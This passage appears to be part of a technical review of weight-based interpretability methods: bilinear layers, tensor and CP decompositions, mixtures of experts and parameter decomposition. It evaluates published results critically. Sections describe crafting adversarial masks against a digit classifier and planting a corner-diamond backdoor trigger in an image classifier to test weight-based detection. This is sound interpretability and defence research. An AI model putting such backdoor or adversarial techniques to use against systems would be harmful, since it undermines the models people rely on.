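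xᵀQx, where Q = Σₖ cₖwₖvₖᵀ.

The entry of Q in row i and column j is the coefficient of the product xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, only the sum of the two matching entries matters, and we can replace Q with its symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors q, the directions that it only stretches or flips, each with its own eigenvalue λ. With eigenvectors of length 1, the output becomes a sum of squares:

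xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

For a single neuron with w = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), the matrices are

```
        | 1  -1 |                        | 1   0 |
w vᵀ =  | 1  -1 |     symmetric part  =  | 0  -1 |
```

The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, and (0, 1), with eigenvalue −1. The neuron therefore computes x₁² − x₂², which we can check by multiplying out (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). The eigenvectors show that the neuron compares the sizes of its two inputs, which is harder to see from the sum and difference given by the rows w and v. The output is 9 − 1 = 8 for both (3, 1) and (−3, 1), because squaring removes the sign.

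Stacking the Q matrices for all the outputs gives a tensor with three dimensions, one for outputs and two for inputs. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no such tensor exists for a layer with a nonlinear activation. Its weight matrices can still be stacked into a three-dimensional table, but that table doesn't describe what the layer computes.

### Reading an image classifier and attacking it

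*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to small classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, each with one bilinear layer. Each digit had its own output direction, and so its own Q with 512 eigenvalues, only a few of which were large. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two to the curve at the bottom. The negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but mostly matched strokes that a 5 shouldn't have. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Retraining the network produced similar top eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

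These clean patterns depended on adding random noise to the training images. Without it, the eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels, although test accuracy was still 97.6%, compared with 98.1% at the best noise levels. The effect of noise on the rank is less clear. The main text reports that noise lowers the rank, but an appendix reports that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay reduces that number.

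The researchers also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. An image is labelled "true" if it resembles a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. A bilinear network trained on this task had one dominant eigenvector, which looked like the target picture. Its eigenvalue was 0.19, and no other exceeded 0.04 in magnitude. This is an easy case for the method, because a squared similarity is high for both a picture and its negative, so one eigenvector can represent the rule almost exactly.

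The best evidence that the eigenvectors matter is that the researchers used them to find a weakness in the network and correctly predict which altered inputs, called adversarial examples, would exploit it. For each of the top ten positive eigenvectors, they calculated a mask, a pattern to add to an image, that overlaps with that eigenvector but is perpendicular to the other nine, so that adding it wouldn't activate them too. They calculated the masks from the weights alone, without using any images or running the network. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3. In a network trained without noise, masks confined to the edge of the image, where pixels are active in fewer than 1% of examples, also worked.

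### Language models and the cost of removing the gate

In a language model, it is harder to know which output directions to study. Pearce and colleagues took theirs from sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of bilinear layers. In a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, one output feature was active after words such as "not" and promoted positive words such as "good" and "safe". Its Q had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). Together they work roughly as an AND gate, because

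ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)².

If a measures negative sentiment and b measures negation, the two squares cancel when only one is present, so the feature activates only when both are. The activation predicted from the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

The researchers chose that circuit as an example, so their results for many features are more informative. In three models with up to 335 million parameters, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The correlations also cover only tokens where the feature was active, so they don't show whether the eigenvectors can predict when a feature will be inactive.

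The result also depends on the autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 with the layer's weights unchanged, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Low rank therefore depends partly on which output directions the researchers chose. Finding good directions took a lot of data, so the analysis of language models wasn't really data-free.

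Removing σ reduces performance only slightly in small models. When Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models on the same data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, the usual gated layer. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. According to the survey, the main practical obstacle is that bilinear models must be trained from scratch, but Pearce and colleagues had also converted an existing model. They gradually removed the nonlinearity from TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. Its final loss was 2.217, compared with 2.168 for the same fine-tuning without the conversion.

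### Several layers at once

Each bilinear layer in a stack doubles the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can multiply up to eight inputs together. With 256 inputs and a constant, a full table of coefficients would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ entries for each output. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) use a stack of bilinear layers called a χ-net. Their algorithm analyses the whole polynomial through its factors, without writing out the full table.

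The algorithm first works upwards from the input, rewriting each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and moving the remaining factor into the next layer. It then works back down, ranking the directions at each connection between layers by their effect on the whole polynomial, so that the lowest-ranked ones can be removed. An SVD of each layer separately doesn't account for the later layers.

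Dooms and colleagues tested this on a three-layer network that recognises digits in photographs of house numbers, and removed about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The table gives the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a measure that gives little weight to very small dimensions.

| Connection | SVD of each layer | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
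| Between layers 1 and 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Between layers 2 and 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| After layer 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

So a network can have a simple structure that isn't visible in any one layer. Xu's truncation of small transformers to rank 64 treated each matrix separately, so it may have missed such structure. *Deep Interpretable Models*, a short summary of the work by Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, adds that the algorithm aims for low rank but also finds sparse connections. After the decomposition, each direction in the first two layers combined only a few others.

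However, this network barely tests whether the method can handle depth. In its first two layers, about 90% of the weight was on products with the constant, which makes those layers nearly linear. The researchers could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. Depth also added little accuracy, since a one-layer χ-net scored 83.8% and the three-layer one 85.4%. ReLU networks of the same depth scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher, although the abstract describes the accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks.

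### Transformers without softmax

Attention is an obstacle too, because it uses softmax, a function that turns attention scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A tensor transformer instead computes two sets of attention scores and multiplies them entry by entry. In *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant* (2026), Riggs compared the designs by training four language models of about 500 million parameters. Bilinear layers did about as well as SwiGLU, and a model that also replaced softmax attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the tensor design could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better than an ordinary transformer, partly because the new attention had more parameters and the smaller models did much worse.

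*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses such models to compare networks by their weights. Two polynomial networks with different matrices can compute the same function, and when they do, their symmetric tensors are identical. Its measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine between two such tensors, adjusted to equal the similarity of the networks' outputs on random Gaussian inputs. It is 1 only if the networks compute the same function up to a positive scale.

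They tested it by adding a backdoor to a bilinear classifier of house numbers. A small black diamond in a corner of the image made the classifier answer "9" 96% of the time. Higher numbers in the table mean a clearer difference between versions of the network saved before and after the backdoor was added.

| What they compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
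| Whole tensors | 0.24 |
| The part of the tensor for the answer "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The tensor comparison found the affected answer without any images of the trigger, but it requires a clean version of the network and doesn't identify the trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better evidence for detecting changes than for finding the components responsible.

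*TensorLens* (Atad et al., 2026) offers the nearest equivalent for ordinary transformers. It expresses a whole transformer as one linear operator built from a tensor, but the operator changes with each input text, so it can't replace an analysis of the weights alone.

Being able to do the algebra hasn't yet led to understanding, even for tensor transformers. In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026), Riggs argues that researchers who study small models should switch to tensor transformers, but admits being unable to interpret one the size of GPT-2 small.

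### When the pieces are unique

The tensor of a bilinear layer is a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the outer product of three vectors: the neuron's row of W, its row of V and its column of P. Such a sum is called a CP decomposition. A matrix can be written as a sum of outer products of two vectors in infinitely many ways, but adding a third vector to each product usually removes that freedom.

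To see why, take a layer with two neurons, which compute x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)². The first output adds them, and the second adds them after doubling the first neuron. The two outputs have these matrices:

```
       | 2  1 |          | 3  1 |               | 2  -1 |
Q₁  =  | 1  1 |    Q₂ =  | 1  1 |    Q₂Q₁⁻¹  =  | 0   1 |
```

Many pairs of directions give the same Q₁, so Q₁ alone can't show that the neurons read (1, 0) and (1, 1). But Q₂ uses the same two directions and changes only their weights. The matrix Q₂Q₁⁻¹ therefore stretches each direction by the ratio of its two weights, which is 2 for (1, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). Because these ratios differ, the two directions are the matrix's only eigenvectors, up to scale, and no other pair fits both outputs. An SVD could not have found them, because it returns orthogonal directions and these are 45 degrees apart. If the second output had doubled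 both neurons' weights, Q₂ would be twice Q₁ and wouldn't have helped.

Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for uniqueness in 1977. For each of the three sets of vectors, let k be the largest number such that any k vectors in the set are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. A decomposition into R pieces, where R is at least 2, is unique apart from order and scale if the three values of k add up to at least 2R + 2. To meet this condition, the pieces must differ enough in all three of their vectors. In the example, each k is 2 and R is 2, so the sum is the required 6. A matrix is a tensor with only one slice, so its third k is 1. The sum is then at most 2R + 1, so a matrix never meets the condition.

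Larger layers may not meet the condition. Each bilinear layer in the children's-story model that Pearce and colleagues studied has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 neurons. The three values of k can add up to at most 1,536, while Kruskal's condition requires at least 4,098. The decomposition could still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that the function a layer computes determines only the symmetric part of its tensor, so different weights can compute the same function. For example, one neuron that multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂ computes the same function as two neurons that square x₁ and x₂, with the second output subtracted from the first.

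Even when a decomposition is unique, its pieces can be meaningless. If x₁ is high for French text and x₂ is high for legal text, a neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)² responds to both, and the decomposition correctly returns that mixture. When the decomposition is only approximate, the pieces also depend on R, the number of pieces chosen. Going from ten pieces to eleven in a CP decomposition can change all of the first ten, whereas adding an eleventh piece to an SVD leaves them unchanged.

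### Thousands of experts from shared factors

In the mixtures of experts described here, each expert is a weight matrix Wₙ, and a gate computes its weight aₙ from the input x. The output is the sum of aₙWₙx. If each expert handled one kind of input, developers could find and edit behaviours expert by expert. But that would take many experts, and giving each one a full matrix would require a lot of memory and compute.

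Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, reduced the cost by storing all the experts as one factorised tensor. In the CP version,

Wₙ = B diag(cₙ) A,

where diag(cₙ) is a diagonal matrix of R numbers. All the experts share A and B, so they read from the same R directions and write to the same R directions. They differ only in how strongly they connect each pair, and an extra expert adds R numbers plus its part of the gate. For a GPT-2 model with 256 experts per block, this cut the parameters in those layers from 14.5 billion to 57 million. The loss was 2.893, compared with 2.876 for an ordinary model of the same size.

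To measure specialisation, the researchers fine-tuned existing image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a factorised layer at or near the end. One expert in a layer of 32 handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while many experts in a layer of 256 handled a single class or a group of similar ones. They then removed experts one at a time and recorded which classes lost accuracy. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the loss from removing one became more concentrated on a single class. This is good evidence of localisation, although some concentration is to be expected once there are about as many experts as classes. For language, the evidence consists of selected examples, such as an expert that was most active on compound adjectives.

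The researchers also edited a classifier of celebrity photographs that often misjudged the age of old women and the hair colour of blond men. They averaged the gate's values over training images of the affected group. Then, without retraining the model, they corrected the output for each new image in proportion to how closely its gate values matched that average.

| Method | Old women, age | All images, age | Blond men, hair | All images, hair |
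|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5% | 89.0% | 40.9% | 95.9% |
| More training on the group | 66.9% | 89.0% | 65.5% | 95.8% |
| A shifted decision threshold | 84.3% | 83.4% | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Correction through experts | 86.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 94.9% |

Correcting through the experts did better than shifting the threshold for every image, but it still lowered overall accuracy on age by 4.4 percentage points. The correction left every expert's weight matrix unchanged, so the result shows that the gate can distinguish these groups fairly well but gives little evidence about what the experts compute.

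A second design makes each expert full-rank. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained layers called mixtures of decoders to replace the MLPs of existing language models. Each expert in these layers is a complete output matrix. A transcoder instead adds one fixed vector for each active feature, so with 32 active features its output is limited to a 32-dimensional space. The experts in a mixture of decoders share one matrix and differ only in how much they scale each of its outputs. For GPT-2, separate matrices for 21,490 experts would need about 51 billion parameters, but the factorised version needs about 19 million, plus the gate and input matrix. The largest replacement, for a layer of Llama-3.2-3B, had 86,015 experts.

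The replacements preserved the original models' loss better than transcoders did at every level of sparsity, and their expressive experts were no less specialised in two tests. Individual experts were about as good as transcoder features at identifying topics such as categories of news. When the researchers amplified experts one at a time, AI judges rated the resulting text about as coherent and consistent in theme as text produced using transcoders.

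The layer copies the original more accurately than a transcoder does, but it is harder to interpret. Its output equals that of a dense MLP with each coordinate multiplied by a number that depends on the active experts. Knowing which experts are active explains the multipliers, but the dense MLP remains as hard to interpret as before. A transcoder's active features explain its whole output.

### The argument for tensorised networks

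Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, argue more broadly for factorised tensors. They propose reshaping a weight matrix into a table with many dimensions and writing it as a chain of small tensors, where neighbouring tensors share an internal index called a bond. Two of the three work at Multiverse Computing, a company that uses such methods to compress AI models. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, for example, becomes three tensors with 44,000 numbers in total if each bond has size 20. A chain with small bonds can still represent a full-rank matrix. The 1,000 by 1,000 identity matrix, for instance, is a chain of three 10 by 10 identity matrices with bonds of size 1.

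Hamreras and colleagues argue that a chain is easier to interpret because it is equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers, so a reader can inspect the values at each bond as well as the final output. Each chain has several such stacks, which they see as complementary views of the computation. But some of this choice comes from the same freedom that makes an ordinary matrix's factors arbitrary. Kruskal's condition doesn't remove that freedom, because these chains are not CP decompositions.

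The measurements don't show that bonds are easier to interpret. Hamreras and colleagues trained a digit classifier containing a two-tensor chain with a bond of size 32. For each bond feature, they looked at the 100 images with the highest values and the 100 with the lowest. At whichever end was purer, 83% of the images showed the same digit on average. The figure was 93% in a control network that had two ordinary linear layers in place of the chain. Both networks were about 98% accurate. In another test, none of the 32 bond features in one trained network was specific to a single digit. A stricter threshold made more of them look specific, but the control network gave similar results at every threshold.

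Hamreras and colleagues conclude that tensorised networks don't have inherently more selective features, but that they offer more internal structure to study. That is reasonable, but they haven't yet shown that the extra structure leads to better explanations. Their comparison with a control network is also a weak test of either claim. The bond values form a table of 1,024 numbers per image, which the researchers averaged down to 32, whereas the control network had only 32 to begin with. At this bond size, the chain also has 3,072 parameters, more than the 2,048 in the matrix it represents, so it imposes no restriction on that matrix. Reducing the bond to as little as 10 does restrict it, but in five training runs at each size, this had no consistent effect on how specific the features were.

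## Splitting a trained network into rank-one parts

Tensor methods work best on networks designed for them, and few networks are. Parameter decomposition tries to write the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of simple parts. Infinitely many such sums are possible, so the method searches for one in which each part affects the network's output on only a few inputs.

### Four demands

Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed a 67-million-parameter language model, make four demands of the parts:

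- They add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any given input.
- On that input, removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each part is as simple as possible.

Their parts are rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ, which work like rank-one adapters, with v·x as the number measured and u as the vector added. Unlike the SVD, parameter decomposition allows more parts than the matrix's rank, because a network in superposition has more features than dimensions. The matrix that stores three features in two dimensions is an example:

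```
| 1  -0.5   -0.5  |   | 1  0  0 |   | 0  -0.5   0 |   | 0  0  -0.5  |
| 0   0.87  -0.87 | = | 0  0  0 | + | 0   0.87  0 | + | 0  0  -0.87 |
```

This matrix has rank 2 but three natural parts, one for each feature. If only the first feature is active, the input is (1, 0, 0) and the other two parts output zero, so removing them doesn't change the result. With only two parts, at least one would have to respond to more than one feature.

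### From whole networks to rank-one parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Each part was a complete set of weights for the network. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to the output, kept the k parts with the highest estimates, and trained the sum of those parts to reproduce the original output. A penalty on singular values pushed the parts towards low rank.

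The method recovered the expected parts, with small errors, in three toy models. In the toy model of superposition, each part held the weights for one feature. Bhagat and colleagues later re-examined another of the three, the model of compressed computation, so it is less clear which parts the method should have found there.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) identified several obstacles to using this method on real models. The method worked only if k was about right, and nobody would know the right value in advance. Gradients are often a poor guide to what removing a part would do. Each part also took up as much memory as the whole network. The paper's replacement method uses rank-one subcomponents and learns which ones are needed for each input by removing the others by random amounts. It also uses much less memory. The 38,912 subcomponents in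 the later language-model decomposition take about 120 million numbers to store, while the same number of complete sets of weights would take about 1.1 trillion.

Christensen and Smith applied the stochastic method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). They trained a two-layer model to find a marker earlier in a sequence and copy the token after it. The decomposition recovered the two expected steps. One subcomponent was enough in five of the six query, key and value matrices, but the last value matrix needed 11 because it had to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost perfectly, but attention in its first layer still differed noticeably, so matching outputs didn't guarantee that the two models computed them in the same way.

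Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one linking Kobe Bryant to basketball and the other linking Tiger Woods to golf. Only 96 subcomponents were active. Suppressing those specific to one sentence made the correct sport much less likely in that sentence and had little effect elsewhere. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so the edit worked in only one direction. Because two sentences leave most of the network unused, the decomposition can build a new solution instead of finding the original one. They added a loss to discourage this.

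In 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a different approach called local loss landscape decomposition. According to Christensen and Smith, it looks for a set of directions in weight space such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct each example's gradient, and its parts can have a rank above one.

### Why removing everything at once is too weak a test

Suppose that, on some input, one part adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would miss their effects. Removing either one alone would change the output by 1.

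Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme example, a decomposition with a separate part for every training text. Each part reproduces the network's output on its own text, where all the other parts are labelled unneeded, and one last part makes the total match the weights. This decomposition passes the joint test perfectly, but it is only a lookup table and reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails if the unneeded parts must be removable in any combination, because leaving some of them in would spoil the output. This stricter requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts is enough for one text and another set is enough for a second text, the two sets together should work for both.

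Nobody can test every combination, and random ones can miss the worst cases. With 100 cancelling pairs like the one above, keeping each part at a random strength between 0 and 1 typically changes the output by about 4, because the errors mostly average out. Removing all the negative parts and keeping all the positive ones changes it by 100. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added an optimisation procedure, called an adversary, that searches for the most damaging removals. When they trained without it, they could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

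An adversary can also be too strong. In superposition, inactive circuits produce a little interference, which mostly cancels out. An adversary could keep only the interference that pushes the output in one direction, causing a decomposition that the researchers would consider valid to fail the test. For evaluation, they therefore have the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't tailor them to the interference in a single text.

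### The losses

In this adversarial version, dated April 2026, a second network predicts the causal importance of each subcomponent at each token, a number g between 0 and 1. The subcomponent is then multiplied by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value, so the subcomponent may be present, absent or anywhere in between. The masked matrix is the sum of all the terms m·uvᵀ. Whatever the subcomponents fail to account for goes into a remainder, Δ = W − Σuvᵀ, which always has an importance of zero.

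Training minimises a weighted sum of these penalties:

| Demand | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The parts add up to the weights | The average squared entry of Δ |
| Few are needed | The sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens |
| The others can go in any combination | The divergence between the original and masked outputs, for random r and for r chosen by the adversary |
| Each is simple | The sum of s·log₂(1 + s) over all subcomponents, where s is a subcomponent's total gᵖ in the batch |

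The divergence is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the second penalty closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The last penalty is needed because a rank-one part can still combine unrelated mechanisms. If two subcomponents write to the same direction u, their sum is u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which also has rank one. Suppose v₁ detects French and v₂ detects computer code. The network needs one subcomponent at each French or code token whether the two are merged or separate, so penalising the number needed per token doesn't favour separating them. In one theoretical construction, 64 circuits could be merged into eight subcomponents this way.

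The simplicity penalty breaks the tie in favour of two separate subcomponents. With four French tokens and four code tokens, the merged subcomponent has s = 8 and a penalty of 8 log₂ 9, or about 25.4. The penalties for two separate ones total 2 × 4 log₂ 5, or about 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this formula by the number of bits needed to describe each subcomponent accurately, but they chose it largely because it worked, and they doubt that it is the best choice.

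The published dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It takes in activations from every layer, at both earlier and later tokens. By a rough count, training it took twice as much computation as training the language model. The subcomponents add up to the model's weights without this network, but identifying which of them matter at a given token requires it, and it is itself uninterpreted.

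### How well the parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the language model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training. An average of 205 were needed at each token position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

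| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed ones in full, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The percentages exaggerate the gaps because the loss falls slowly late in training. A loss increase of only 0.01 corresponds to 18% of the compute. Even so, keeping only the subcomponents with nonzero importance lowers the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about a fifth. The supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore have a substantial combined effect.

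A more serious problem was that the divergence from the original model grew with more adversarial search, from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the masked model's predictions were far worse than uniform guessing. The adversary had to use the same removals for all 128 texts in the batch, so it was probably not just exploiting noise in individual texts.

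The third demand therefore holds approximately for random removals but not for the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition needs to withstand only the removals researchers are likely to make when they study or edit a model. This standard is sensible for exploratory work but gives little assurance about removals nobody has tried.

Other tests give mixed evidence on whether the subcomponents reflect real structure. When the researchers varied the number of subcomponents available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. This suggests that the method doesn't keep splitting the network into narrower parts just because more subcomponents are available.

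Different random starts gave noticeably different subcomponents. The average cosine similarity between a subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.48 for u, 0.52 for v and 0.28 for the whole rank-one matrix. Untrained subcomponents scored much lower, at 0.13 for u and v and 0.01 for the matrix, but the trained figures are still too low to show that the decomposition is identifiable. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that there may be many equally good decompositions.

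### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders, the sparse imitations of MLPs, also come in a cross-layer version, where each feature contributes to the outputs of later layers as well. Bushnaq and colleagues compared replacing all four of the model's MLPs with ordinary transcoders, cross-layer transcoders, or their own subcomponents. The subcomponents raised the loss least for a given number of active units, under all three ways of counting those units.

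However, they had trained the subcomponents to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. The subcomponents' advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the final output as well. With 16 active features per layer, one set of these transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the subcomponents.

Those transcoders did well only when each one received the original model's activations, as in training. When they received activations already altered by the earlier replacements, they raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly on the original ones, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors. The subcomponents raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested, so their main advantage is stability rather than accuracy.

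Subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. In each trial, a language model tried to pick out the one text that didn't activate a unit among several that did. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, without a known right answer, nobody can verify whether a transcoder's features are genuine or artefacts of reconstruction. Subcomponents are more closely tied to the model because they must add up to its weights, but the results differ between runs, so subcomponents could be artefacts too.

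### Attention spread over several heads

Parameter decomposition can also find computations that involve more than one attention head. It treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, so a single subcomponent can affect all of them. The key matrices work the same way. In each head, the attention score between positions i and j is then a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

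Σ (v_q·xᵢ)(u_qᵀRu_k)(v_k·xⱼ).

Here u_q and u_k are the parts of the write vectors that belong to that head, and R is the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply for the distance between the two positions. The distance affects only the middle factor, so each subcomponent detects the same thing at every distance.

In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents was active at nearly every token and interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. This behaviour was spread over several heads, although researchers often attribute it to a single "previous token head".

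The same query subcomponent also interacted with a key subcomponent that responded to punctuation and line breaks, and this interaction drew attention to the last boundary in the text. Another query subcomponent responded to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and interacted with a key subcomponent that detected "it". Together they distinguished "it is" from "she is", although they often connected a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

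The ablation is much stronger evidence than the finding that most subcomponents have weights in several heads, because none of the penalties discourages a subcomponent from spreading across heads. There is also some reason to doubt this layer's decomposition. Only 848 of its subcomponents were in use, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

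### Six subcomponents or 150

The researchers then traced individual predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else switched off, and found six that gave "her" a probability of 0.895. One path through these subcomponents carried information about the princess's sex forward through attention, and another started from "lost" and made a pronoun more likely. The same six also worked for "The lady lost".

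The six-subcomponent explanation was badly incomplete. When an adversary could switch other subcomponents back on, the probability of the right answer fell below 0.0005. The six could produce that answer, but they couldn't outweigh the computations that favoured other words. A search that included the adversary found a set of 150 subcomponents, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

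A second case showed how the simpler search can hide an important layer. After "< u , v", the model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at that position lowered the probability to 0.015. In the set found with the adversary, the same removal left the probability close to 1 when everything outside the set stayed off, but lowered it to 0.021 with adversarial masks. Drori found a similar problem with small circuits in weight-sparse models.

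Even the larger sets don't fully explain the predictions. The researchers measured how strongly each subcomponent influenced later ones on a particular prompt, but not how the later values depend on the earlier ones in general, so the model's output can't be calculated from these measurements alone.

### An edit by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model's emoticon predictions. Six subcomponents in one MLP output matrix responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. The researchers changed one of these so that the model would complete the emoticon with "o", making a surprised face. They kept v, which detects the emoticon, and replaced u:

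W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ.

Here ô is the direction for the token "o" in the unembedding matrix, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The new write vector, −αô, has a minus sign because v·x is negative when this subcomponent detects an emoticon, so their product pushes the model towards "o". The edit is a rank-one update, like a rank-one LoRA adapter, but the researchers chose both vectors by reading the model's weights instead of by training.

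For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix to make the same change while leaving other predictions alone. Adapters trained on ten examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

The researchers chose this task because the model had subcomponents devoted to it, so the edit is a favourable example. They also measured success only at tokens where the edited subcomponent was important, which leaves out emoticons handled by the other five. The experiment is good evidence that this subcomponent works as described, but not that editing by hand gives better control than training. The advantage of editing by hand is that it needs no labelled examples, although it does need the decomposition.

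### Do mechanisms add up?

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, which Olah and colleagues doubt. In their example, two opposite features share a weight of 2. Giving each feature its own part of 2 would make the total 4. A third part of −2 would correct the total, but removing that part alone would change the output, which violates the requirement about combinations. The best option left is a single part of 2 that serves both features.

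This may already happen in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when v·x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. We would expect this if two features shared a weight in this way. The simplicity penalty can separate mechanisms that share only an output direction, but not two that use the same weight. If we call the shared weight one mechanism with two uses, the decomposition is correct, but the part is still polysemantic.

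Even if the subcomponents' weights sum to the network's original weights, their effects may not be additive. Suppose a ReLU neuron becomes active only when its input exceeds 1.5, and two subcomponents each contribute 1. Neither has any effect alone, but together they produce an output of 0.5. Someone who studied them separately would miss this. Using a measure they describe as crude, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how often pairs of subcomponents contribute strongly to the same neurons at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs overlapped little, but a few subcomponents overlapped with almost all the others.

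Some mechanisms may also need more than one rank-one part, as the copying task did. Bushnaq and colleagues can group subcomponents that are important at the same tokens, but this grouping misses mechanisms whose parts act at different positions in the text.

### Larger networks

A large network may have no definite set of mechanisms to find, as Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, and the differences between their runs are consistent with this. But their small model keeps most of its performance with 205 of about 10,000 subcomponents, which it couldn't do if it used all its weights on every input. This is reasonable evidence that the model is partly modular, even if there are several ways to divide it up.

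Tests on single matrices in other models have been less encouraging. Yan and colleagues found that subcomponents trained with the adversarial method's original loss didn't reproduce the models accurately enough to compare circuits, so they had to train the subcomponents to match the output of the matrix itself.

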